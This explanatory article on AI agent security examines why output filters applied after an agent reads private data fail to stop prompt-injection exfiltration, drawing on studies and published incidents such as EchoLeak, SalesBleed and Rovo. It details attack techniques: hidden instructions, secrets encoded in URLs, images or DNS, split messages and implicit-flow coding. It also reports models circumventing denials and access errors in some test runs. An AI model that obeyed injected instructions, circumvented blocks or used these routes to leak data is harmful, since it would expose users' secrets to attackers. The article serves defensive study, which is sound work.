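# What output filtering cannot undo once an AI agent has read sensitive data

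## How an AI agent takes in data, and where checks can sit

Output filtering means inspecting what an AI system produces, whether text or a proposed action, and passing, altering or blocking it before it takes effect. A simple chatbot's output is a reply on a screen. An AI agent can also take actions, because it is a language model run in a loop that lets it call tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, and read what they return.

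An agent that can access a mailbox reads private data, which it could later disclose, and text written by strangers, which may contain instructions aimed at the agent. Both stay in its input and can influence everything it does afterwards. An output filter acts only after the agent has read them, so its effect depends on the order of events inside the agent.

### The agent loop

A language model produces text and executes nothing. Other software has to carry out whatever the text requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, breaks the loop into five steps:

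1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the tool's result.
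5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model stops requesting tools.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, and it grows with every cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each prompt is an exact prefix of the next, so that the servers can reuse earlier computation. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the user's next message is added to the whole history. Text that enters at the third tool call is therefore still part of the input at the fortieth. When the context approaches its length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, but this does not guarantee that an earlier item's influence is gone.

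### One sequence for instructions, secrets and strangers' text

The model receives the user's request, a secret the agent has looked up and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers divide the sequence with role tags, which mark the source of each passage, such as the user or a tool. In training, models learn to give some roles more weight than others and to treat tool results as information rather than instructions.

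A programmer can use a parameterised query to send a database the command and the data separately, and the database will never run the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since they only predict the next token from the text so far. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges, but adds that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, while a language model is inherently confusable.

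Prompt injection exploits the missing division between instructions and data. An attacker hides instructions in untrusted content, which is text that someone other than the user or operator may have written or altered. The model then follows those instructions as if the user had given them. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) recalls coining the term a few years earlier by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases.

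Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much a model's internal representation of a text's role depends on the role tags around it. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the roles apart from the model's internal activations. Because the copies differed only in their tags, the classifier could learn only from the tags' effects. They then tested it on text that sounded like a user's request but sat inside tool tags. In three models, the classifier rated this text 79 to 88% likely to be the user's, so the style outweighed the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent give up data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

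The same researchers also found that plain injections mostly fail. They asked an agent with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page, and ordinary commands hidden in the page succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. When they added forged reasoning to the same command, written to look like the model's own and to justify obeying, the rate rose to between 56 and 70%. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the results suggest that training protects against familiar wording more than it teaches a model to track where text came from.

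### Alice's mail assistant

Suppose Alice has a mail assistant with four tools, which let it look up her 16-digit account number, read her inbox, send mail and fetch web pages. This example is based on one that Dongol (2026) analysed with machine-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*.

Alice asks whether this morning's message from her bank affects her account. The model requests an account lookup, and the application adds her account number to the context. The model then requests her inbox, and the application adds the bank's message, which announces a new statement. The model answers that the message concerns her account and that she doesn't need to do anything. The run contains two reads and no outgoing call.

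Now suppose an attacker wrote the message. It looks like a bank notice, but it also contains a hidden instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website, with the account number written into the page's address. The number is already in the context when the message arrives. If the model follows the instruction, the request alone completes the theft, because the attacker's server records the address. The model then gives Alice much the same answer as before. In Dongol's formal model, an injected call only delays the planned step, so the task still finishes and there is no missing result to alert the user.

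Asking a question that needed no account number would not have helped Alice much, because an injection can instruct the agent to look up the number and then request the page. Dongol's analysis therefore treats any data that an injection could fetch through a tool as data the agent holds from the start.

### Secrets and untrusted text

The account number and the attacker's message cause different problems. A secret makes later outputs dangerous to release, because once the number is in the context, any email or page request might contain it. Even without an attacker, the assistant could put the number in a message to Alice's plumber by mistake.

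Once an agent has read untrusted text, its later decisions are dangerous to trust. Even an assistant that held no secrets could, after reading the attacker's message, send mail in Alice's name or give her a false summary. The text does not have to contain a command. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates attribution confusion, in which the agent mistakes data for an instruction, from judgment manipulation, in which the data skews a decision without giving an instruction. The agent's decision *J*(*q*, *d*), such as a score for a submitted paper, depends on the user's query *q* and the untrusted data *d*. The decision has integrity if it stays the same when an adversary changes only the parts of *d* that are irrelevant to the task. This is hard to secure because the agent has to read *d* to decide.

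Attackers already exploit the gap between the two. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and includes a request to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT.

A single read can bring in both sensitive data and untrusted content. Alice's inbox, for example, contains her password-reset notices and whatever strangers send her. Designs that label data, discussed later, therefore record confidentiality and trust separately.

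### The three conditions for data theft

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data through an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. Alice's assistant meets all three conditions. The account lookup and the inbox supply private data, the inbox and fetched pages supply untrusted content, and the mail tool and the page fetcher can both send data out.

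The page fetcher therefore both brings in strangers' text and provides an exit for Alice's data. Security engineers call such an exit a sink, and they call the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it exfiltration. Sinks are easy to overlook. Willison notes that data can be transmitted when an image loads or when the user clicks a link. Even the summary on Alice's screen may therefore be a sink.

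Removing any one condition stops this kind of theft. UT Austin's lecture slides *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* recommend counting the conditions before a run starts, and note that the task often makes one of them unavoidable. An assistant that summarises incoming mail must read strangers' text, so its builder can only restrict its access to private data or its ability to send data out.

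Theft is possible when the conditions are met, but it may still be unlikely. Most attempts against ChatGPT that OpenAI knows of fail because the trained model refuses. The conditions also cover only theft. An injected command to delete Alice's mail needs no outward channel, and a diagram that Willison published of a related rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", widens the third condition to either changing state or communicating externally.

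### Where a check can sit

A builder can place checks at five points in the run. The table traces the run in which the attacker wrote the bank message.

| Position of the check | What it examines in Alice's run | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Before a read | The request to look up the number or open the inbox | Before the first read, nothing sensitive or untrusted has entered the context |
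| When a result enters the context | The attacker's message, on its way to the model | The account number is in the context; the message is not |
| Before a tool call | The request to fetch the attacker's page | Both are in the context, and the message has shaped the request |
| On the final answer | The summary for Alice | The number has left |
| In later log review | The record of the whole run | The run is over |

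The check on the final answer works worst here because it examines only a harmless summary, yet developers can easily choose it by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for people building agents, warns that output checks run only for the agent that produces the final output, and advises putting validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Real systems usually combine checks at several positions. *SafeHarness* (2026) filters incoming content, passes it to the model, checks the resulting tool call first against the agent's privileges and then for safety, and saves a checkpoint of the resulting state. The privilege check comes first because it takes little computation and avoids a more demanding safety review of calls that would be rejected anyway. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent with two checks, the first of which scans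 tool results before they enter the context. The second reviews riskier actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so hostile text in a tool result cannot reach it directly.

A check's name doesn't reliably show where it sits. Claude Code scans results before the model reads them, but it only attaches a warning to a suspicious result, which still enters the context. In OpenAI's software kit for agents, the check on the user's request starts at the same time as the agent by default. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the model may already have run tools by the time this check triggers, and a developer has to change a setting to make the agent wait. The kit can also check what a tool returns and replace it with a rejection message. This happens early enough to keep the number out of the context in the account lookup, but too late to protect it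 in the case of the page fetcher, because the outgoing request has already delivered it.

Developers cannot add their own checks at some points. When a model uses Anthropic's own web search or web fetch, the loop normally runs on Anthropic's servers, and the model receives the results before the developer's application does. OpenAI's tool checks do not cover the tools that OpenAI hosts. An assessor therefore has to ask where each tool runs before accepting that a check covers it.

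Log review comes last. Attackers often need several tries to get an injection right, and a run of failed tool calls may expose an attack early. David C therefore suggests recording the model's full input and output along with its tool calls.

### What a late check leaves in place

When an AI agent reads data, the content enters the model's context, and the model produces every later output from that context and anything added to it. An output filter can block or change an individual output, but it can't remove the content from the context. If the filter blocks an output, the model produces the next one from a context that still contains the content, and usually a notice that the output was blocked.

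Claude Code follows this sequence. When its second check denies an action, the denial returns to the same agent as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path. Anthropic chose this design so that a wrong denial would not end a long task, and it is also sensible when the agent has made an honest mistake. But it gives a hijacked agent more attempts too, until the system stops it after three denials in a row or twenty in total.

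Blocking still helps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the system blocks it before execution. If a check recognises the account number in the address and denies the fetch, the attacker learns nothing from that attempt. But the check must succeed again on every later output, at every sink, for as long as *r* remains.

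Getting back to *C* means discarding the context and anything the run has written elsewhere. In Dongol's model, a new session empties the context, but content from earlier sessions stays in the agent's memory, where later steps may still use it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a web agent that read one manipulated product page, saved the injected instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites. Resetting the agent also cannot delete data that is already on an attacker's server.

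Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, its builder must constrain it so that the input cannot trigger any consequential action. The constraint has to be in force by the time the agent reads the input. If the agent can still send mail for even one step afterwards, injected instructions can make it send a message in that step.

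## What a check on the output can and cannot stop

### The main kinds of output filter

An output filter compares what the model has produced with something prepared in advance, such as a known secret, a written policy or a list of approved recipients. Suppose Alice's assistant has looked up her account number and now requests an email to her plumber. Five kinds of filter could examine the request before the mail tool runs:

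- A pattern matcher searches the text for known secrets, or for anything in a secret's format, such as 16 digits in a row. It gives the same answer every time.
- A trained classifier scores the text by its resemblance to past examples of leaks or attacks. It can recognise wording that no written rule anticipates, but it returns a probability, and the developer has to pick the score at which to block.
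- A second model acts as judge. It receives the proposed email, usually with a written policy and sometimes with part of the conversation, and allows or denies it.
- A redactor deletes the sensitive part and lets the rest through, so the plumber gets the email without the number.
- A destination allow-list ignores the text and looks up the recipient or web address in a list of approved ones.

An allow-list of trusted websites is hard to fool with wording, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) identifies two weaknesses. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them. Links shown to the user can also leak data, and for these Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating any unlisted site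 as a public channel, which private data may not enter.

### Where output filters work well

Filters work best against accidental leaks, because no attacker is adapting to the filter. If the assistant pastes Alice's account number into the email to her plumber, a pattern matcher blocks the email, whatever led the model to write it. The builder can add the matcher without retraining the model or redesigning the agent, and running it takes almost no computation.

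Better training has made such accidents rarer but hasn't ended them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, covers tests in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions. GPT-6 Astra's rate of data exfiltration was 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a policy on when to ask for approval lowered the older model's rate to 8.8% but left Astra's about the same, at 4.5%. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

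Filters also catch some attacks that get past a model's training. ChatGPT has a check called Safe Url for cases where a prompt injection has misled the model. According to OpenAI, it detects when information the assistant learned in the conversation is about to go to a third party. The check then either shows the information to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

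An automatic check can also block more dangerous actions than the user would. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked them to approve its actions. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews risky actions, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Willison attributes the testers' low refusal rate to confirmation fatigue, and points out that the automatic check still lets 11% through.

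### What happens before a check on the final answer

These benefits depend on the filter running before the action takes effect. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the filter examines only the agent's reply. The agent automatically previewed any web address in the user's message, and the user always asked for a summary of a page. The researchers placed a secret in the agent's context and hid an instruction in the page's metadata, which the user never sees. The agent sent the secret out in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on its output missed 95% of the successful attacks.

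The agent ran on a small, 7-billion-parameter model with a minimal system prompt, so the 89% is weak evidence of how current models would behave. The 95% is more informative because it depends mainly on where the check is placed. The reply was harmless, as in Alice's run, so even a better classifier would have found nothing wrong with it.

By the time an agent writes its final answer, its tools may have sent emails, uploaded files or changed records. Redacting the account number from Alice's reply also does not delete other copies the application may have made. A log of tool calls contains the number that the lookup returned, and so does the conversation history. If the agent keeps a memory between sessions, the number may be there too. The full logging that David C recommends for spotting attacks also stores it.

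Stronger settings may also leave copies of the data in place. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that this optional ChatGPT setting, which restricts outside connections, does not change memory or whether conversations may be used to improve models. Users have to adjust those separately.

The company that runs the model also receives the secret before any output filter can act, because the context goes to its servers. A builder can avoid this by running the model locally, as Lan and colleagues did, or by keeping the secret out of the context. Even a filter in front of every tool call does not remove the log entry or the company's copy.

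### Why the text does not reveal what influenced it

Even a filter in the right place checks only the output the agent produced, but whether that output leaks a secret depends on what the agent would have produced if the secret had been different.

Suppose the assistant requests the weather page for Leeds. If it would have requested that page whatever Alice's account number was, the request reveals nothing about the number. But if it was following a hidden instruction to request Leeds when the number's last digit is odd and York when it is even, anyone who can observe the request learns whether the digit is odd. The request is identical in both cases, so a filter that receives only the request cannot tell them apart.

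Computer scientists express this as a condition called noninterference. As Dongol explains it, any two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to the observer. Checking this requires comparing runs or tracking how data moves within one, so the text of a single output is not enough.

The same limit applies to untrusted text. An agent may email Alice's accountant to use new payment details because Alice asked it to, or because a stranger's message in her inbox told it to. The email can be worded the same way in both cases, so a check on the output may not be able to tell them apart.

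An attacker can also have the agent disguise a secret in its output, for example by writing digits as words or re-encoding the secret in another alphabet or number system. A filter can reverse any transformation its designer anticipated, but the attacker can describe a new one in the injected instructions, and a capable model will apply it. A judge model will recognise more of these disguises than a pattern matcher, but it has to work out the code itself, whereas the agent was told the code in plain words.

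Splitting the secret across several messages defeats a filter that examines each message alone. When Lan and colleagues had their agent send the secret in pieces, the leakage measurable in any single request fell by 73%, and simple data-loss-prevention rules, which scan outgoing traffic for sensitive content, no longer caught it. A filter could combine everything the agent has sent to each destination, but it would then have to recognise fragments as small as one digit, which also appear in many harmless messages. Lan and colleagues found that instructions to the model offered limited protection, while domain allow-lists and checks on redirects worked considerably better.

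### Three attacks that need no injection

If a judge model reads the same conversation as the agent, anyone who can influence that conversation can also influence the verdict. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* with three attacks in which the attacker makes requests of someone else's agent without injecting commands. In their running example, Emily wants the mental health diagnosis of her ex-husband, Mark, which Jane's agent holds.

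The main defence they attacked was a long prompt that other researchers had found by automated search. It tells the agent to act as a strict state machine that responds to a request for information by checking the sender's identity, asking Mark for consent, and waiting for his reply. The procedure is sound once it starts, but it starts only if the model recognises that someone is requesting information.

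In the *Collaborative Workspace Lure*, Emily creates a shared page of professional notes with a blank section for Jane. The agent treats filling it in as ordinary teamwork and writes down the diagnosis. In the *Semantic Obfuscation Attack*, Emily lists true and false statements about Mark's health and asks the agent to clean up the database. The agent deletes the false entries, which discloses the diagnosis without writing it, because only the true entries remain. In the *Channel Decoupling Attack*, Emily sends an email asking the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page contains a request for the full details. The email reply looks harmless, and the agent does not connect it with what it writes on the page.

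The researchers ran each attack three times in 105 scenarios and measured the share of sensitive items that leaked. They also measured how often the agent completed harmless tasks. FlowSeal, in the last row of the table, is their own defence.

| Defence | Workspace lure | Obfuscation | Decoupling | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt requiring consent | 31.8% | 54.7% | 13.3% | 75.9% |
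| State-machine prompt | 52.2% | 75.6% | 43.8% | 44.7% |
| Stricter state-machine prompt | 51.8% | 69.7% | 39.7% | 60.7% |
| Prompt to reason about privacy norms | 89.9% | 67.7% | 43.8% | 56.8% |
| Second model filtering the output | 62.2% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 72.4% |

The state-machine prompt had held leaks to 1.9–3.0% against the attacks it was built to stop, but against the new attacks it did worse than the simpler consent prompt it replaced. The output filter let through more than half of the items in all three attacks, and it blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed only a quarter of its harmless tasks.

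In FlowSeal, ordinary code outside the model decides whether to run a content check. Before the run, the data's owner or an automated process registers each sensitive record, along with its owner and permitted recipients. The code intercepts every tool call and tracks which records may have influenced the agent. From the start, it treats all registered records as possible influences. When the agent tries to write or share something, the code allows the call if the destination is trusted and blocks it if the destination is blacklisted. If the destination is unknown and not authorised to receive the tracked records, the code calls a content checker.

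Everything up to this point is deterministic, so Emily cannot get past it by persuasion. The content checker, however, is a language model. It receives only the protected records and the proposed output, not the conversation, and returns "safe" or "blocked". Because it can compare the output with the records, it can detect paraphrases and selective deletions that a filter reading only the output would miss. The researchers prove that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorised destination unless the checker wrongly returns "safe".

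They also tested how much depends on the checker by replacing it with fixed answers. When the replacement blocked every message that reached it, the workspace lure caused 1.3% of items to leak, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. When the replacement approved every message, the agent completed 79.4% of those tasks and 24.9% of items leaked. The fixed rules ensure that the check happens, but they can't identify which messages to an unknown recipient are harmless.

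FlowSeal raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and the running time by 37%. It also stops some sharing that should go ahead. When the researchers made the requests legitimate and had the data's owner consent whenever asked, agents with FlowSeal shared the requested records only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61 to 86% for agents with the other defences tested. Agents with FlowSeal also asked for consent less often than the others.

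In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the obfuscation attack leaked 34.7% of items past a judge model that could only give advice, and none past FlowSeal. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, but leak rates barely changed with two other models. The study did not cover prompt injection, which could shape the proposed output that the checker reads. FlowSeal protects only registered records, and in one test it released a health detail that nobody had registered.

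### Leaks through the choice between permitted actions

In the obfuscation attack, each decision to keep or delete an entry discloses one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Any choice that an outsider can observe leaks information in the same way, even if every option is harmless. This is called an implicit flow, and it is also a problem for systems that label their data.

Alice's 16-digit account number is one of 10<sup>16</sup> possibilities, so if it is random, it holds log<sub>2</sub>(10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 53.2 bits. Suppose a filter lets the assistant fetch only from a list of *N* harmless web addresses, and the attacker can see which one it fetches each time. Each fetch then discloses up to log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits. There are *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible sequences of *k* fetches, so the attacker can learn the whole number once *N*<sup>*k*</sup> reaches 10<sup>16</sup>.

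| Permitted addresses | Bits per fetch | Fetches for the whole number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 64 | 6 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 4 |

With ten addresses, each fetch stands for one digit of the number, and with 10,000 addresses, each stands for four. No request contains any part of the number itself, so a pattern matcher won't detect it.

The builder can limit the number of fetches. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an early attack that sent one character per page. At the time, ChatGPT opened at most ten pages per prompt, which limited the leak to ten characters. The cap works only if the agent also has few addresses to choose from. Ten fetches, each to one of ten addresses, carry 33 bits and leave the attacker with a million candidates for a 16-digit number. If there are 64 addresses, the same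 ten fetches carry 60 bits, enough for the whole number.

A ban on visiting the same address twice in a session also helps most when the list is short. With ten addresses, the agent could produce fewer than 10 million different sequences, including those that skip some addresses. That is about 23 bits, enough to narrow the account number to roughly a billion possibilities. With 64 addresses, the ban makes almost no difference, because nine fetches without repeats can distinguish 99.9% of all account numbers.

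Real channels carry less than these upper limits because requests may arrive out of order, a cache may answer some of them before they reach the attacker's server, and the model may make mistakes in a long coding scheme. The attacker may also need less than the full number. If the first six digits identify Alice's bank and the attacker knows the bank, only 33 bits remain.

### What OpenAI's link check limits

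OpenAI's published link check is designed to stop an agent from writing a secret into a web address. OpenAI's crawler scans the public web, much as a search engine does, and builds an index of addresses without access to any user's conversations. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the check looks for that exact address in the index. The page loads if the address is there; otherwise, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

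An address that the agent has just built from Alice's account number is very unlikely to be in the index, so the check stops the attack on her mail assistant described earlier. Redirects from trusted sites are also less of a risk, because the check depends on the full address rather than the site's reputation.

The check appears to still be in use. In March 2026, OpenAI was applying Safe Url to page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser and to searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT uses its scans of websites to decide which links need the user's approval, and it asks about every link to a site that has opted out of scanning. In early December 2026, the *Lockdown Mode* page still listed protections against exfiltration through web addresses, though it did not mention the index.

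The check reduces how much data a single fetch can carry. An address composed by the agent can hold the whole account number and more, while one from the index carries at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, where *N* is the number of indexed addresses whose visitors the attacker can observe. The check does not keep *N* small. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, notes that a larger website probably already has 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that an attacker could extend the code to thousands of pages. OpenAI acknowledges this route in its technical paper. In July 2026, Willison reported a similar leak from Claude through links on the attacker's own pages.

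OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak user data through the web address itself. The page may still contain hostile instructions, and the user may approve a bad link. Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages, which OpenAI says keeps live requests from leaving its network. The attacker then learns nothing from the agent's choice of page, but the user gives up live browsing.

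### Repeated attempts

An attacker who can send Alice one email can send her 100. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent. It then has a 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37% chance of catching all 100, and about a 63% chance of missing at least one. Willison has long argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%.

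Real attempts are not independent. A deterministic filter gives the same result each time it checks the same email, so resending a blocked email achieves nothing. Attackers also learn from failures, and they can practise on their own copy of a product before sending anything to Alice. An attacker who has found a gap that way needs only one attempt. The 99% is an average over attacks that the testers chose, so it doesn't necessarily apply to the attack that a real attacker chooses.

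Published results show that repeated attempts are not independent. According to a system card that Anthropic released in February 2026, quoted by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have exceeded 99% after 25 attempts. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Evidently, attacks succeeded early in some test scenarios and failed every time in others.

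The agent can also try to get around a block on its own. OpenAI tested how its models respond after a second model denies an action and tells them not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an access error or similar restriction in the working environment, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. No attacker was involved in these tests, and most of the situations were low-stakes.

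Defences have often looked stronger in their developers' tests than they proved to be. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face. Dongol reports that these attacks bypassed twelve recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). One of the twelve was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The result shows that a high score against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how a defence will perform against an opponent who adapts, though it doesn't show that every defence developed after 2025 will fail.

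Developers have since trained and tested their models against stronger opponents. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect prompt injection through a large public competition. Their group included members from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI institutes.

Newer models resist injection much better. In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections per query, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test, with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 competitions and OpenAI's safeguards switched on. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The per-query rate makes the risk look much smaller, so an assessor who is given only that rate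 should ask what happens after 15 or 200 attempts.

Anthropic has reported an even better result for Claude Code, which Willison quotes. In July 2026 the testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts against three Claude models running in auto mode, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None succeeded. If all 720 attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 0.4% would be unlikely. But attempts within a scenario resemble one another. If those in each scenario always succeeded or failed together, the test would be equivalent to only 72 trials and could not rule out a rate of about 4%.

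Willison would like more independent confirmation, and suggests an attack that auto mode might not stop. A coding agent reads in a software package's documentation that it should download some files with an ordinary-looking command before running the tests. The command fetches a program that steals the user's data. Developers run commands like this every day. To block the attack, a check would need information about what the program does when it runs, which the command doesn't contain.

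## Published attacks in which the check came too late

Researchers have published attacks on commercial agents that follow much the same steps as the theft from Alice. Most of these products had a check, but it either ran after the agent had read both the private data and the attacker's text, or examined the wrong thing.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a user's email, documents and chats to answer questions about work. On 11 June 2025 the security company Aim Labs published an attack on it called EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software flaws. Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, describes EchoLeak as a crafted email that poisons Copilot's context and makes it leak data.

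The attacker emailed someone at the target company, who did not have to click on anything. When that person later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, so the attacker's instructions and the private data entered the same context. Copilot followed the instructions and put sensitive information into the web address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, and the request carried the information out.

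Aim Labs' email attack on Copilot had to get past three checks. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections, a redactor removed outside links from Copilot's answer, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. The classifier ran early enough to keep the email away from the model, but it had to recognise the attack from its wording and failed to. The other two checks ran after Copilot had read the email and the sensitive data. The redactor missed one way of writing a link, and an approved Microsoft service passed the image request on to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected.

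Images were already a known way to exfiltrate data. According to Zenity, Johann Rehberger had used an image to get data out of a Bing agent on 18 June 2023, almost two years earlier.

### The public GitHub issue

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. In 2025, researchers showed that a stranger could use someone else's coding assistant to make private material public. In Microsoft's account of the attack, the stranger opens an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, asking for information from a private repository to be posted in a comment. When someone with access to both repositories has an agent handle the issue, the agent reads the private repository and posts what it finds.

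GitHub's access controls applied to both the read and the comment, and they allowed both because the user was entitled to read the private repository and comment on the public one. The controls did not account for a stranger having asked for the two actions together.

The attack leaked the data through an ordinary comment on GitHub itself, so a list of approved websites would not have helped. A pattern matcher could have stopped a comment that contained a password. But a private repository may also hold release plans or customers' names, which look like any other text in a comment.

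GitHub has since added an option to its server for agents to label issues and files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as private. An agent that enforces the labels can refuse to post publicly once its context contains both kinds of content. Developers have to turn the labels on, and GitHub's own command-line agent enforces them only as an experiment and for selected tools.

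A later attack called GitLost did face a check designed for this purpose. GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked credentials, writes that GitHub's guardrails should have blocked the request but failed after the attacker changed one word of the prompt. GitGuardian concludes that the injection started the incident, while excessive access determined what the attacker could reach. In the 2025 attack, too, an agent with access only to the public repository would have had nothing private to post.

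### SalesBleed in Salesforce Agentforce

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce agents to work with customer records. Some of those records come from strangers, because Salesforce's standard Web-to-Lead feature lets anyone submit details through a public form. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that researchers at Zenity hid instructions in such a form. When an agent later processed the record during its normal work, it looked up other customers' company names and deal sizes and sent them out. Nobody at the target company had to click on anything, and the attacker never logged in.

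Salesforce had a check that redacts links to sites the company has not approved. Zenity's researchers got around it by sending the data through the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. A computer looks up a site's name before connecting to it, and the name can contain data, so information can leak before any page loads.

Zenity reported the problem in June 2026, and Salesforce had closed the gap in its redaction by 18 August. According to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, the security company Noma had reported an earlier injection attack on Agentforce in July 2025, and within six weeks Salesforce stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses. Less than a year later, Zenity's researchers found a way to send data out that those controls did not cover.

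Both repairs closed a route by which data could leave but, as reported, did not change what the agent could access. Zenity's researchers note that they could have instructed the agent to request anything its query tool could reach. If someone finds another route out, the same records will be available again.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an agent for Atlassian's workplace software, which includes Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a demonstration that closely resembles the attack on Alice's mail assistant:

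1. The user uploads a file from the internet that contains hidden instructions, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets.
2. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, which brings private data into its context.
3. Following the hidden instructions, Rovo adds this data to the end of an address on the attacker's website and opens it.
4. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the website's log.

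Rovo did not ask for approval before opening the address. A user who returns to the conversation later sees the suggested ticket changes and no trace of the theft. This attack used an uploaded file, but PromptArmor, a security company, lists support tickets and connected outside services among other possible ways in.

Administrators can turn off web search for their whole organisation, but this didn't stop the attack because Rovo still had the tool that opens search results. An assessor should therefore test such a setting by asking the agent to open a harmless page on a server the assessor controls, then checking the server's log.

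The page-opening tool also accepted any address the agent composed. A link check like OpenAI's would very probably have blocked the request. It would have had to cover images too, because Rovo displays images from its own answers, which can leak data the same way as in EchoLeak.

PromptArmor reported the flaws to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked PromptArmor and assigned a case number, but sent nothing further despite more than two months of follow-ups. Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published.

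### Agents that run without approval

Many agents ask the user before they take a risky action, but users can often turn this off. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs on the developer's own computer. Researchers at Adversa AI set it to autopilot mode, in which it acts without asking, and had it read one web page. The page contained instructions encoded so that safety filters could not read them. The agent decoded them and treated the result as its own plan. Within 28 seconds, a file of the kind that holds production passwords had reached the researchers' server, and nothing on the screen showed that it had been sent.

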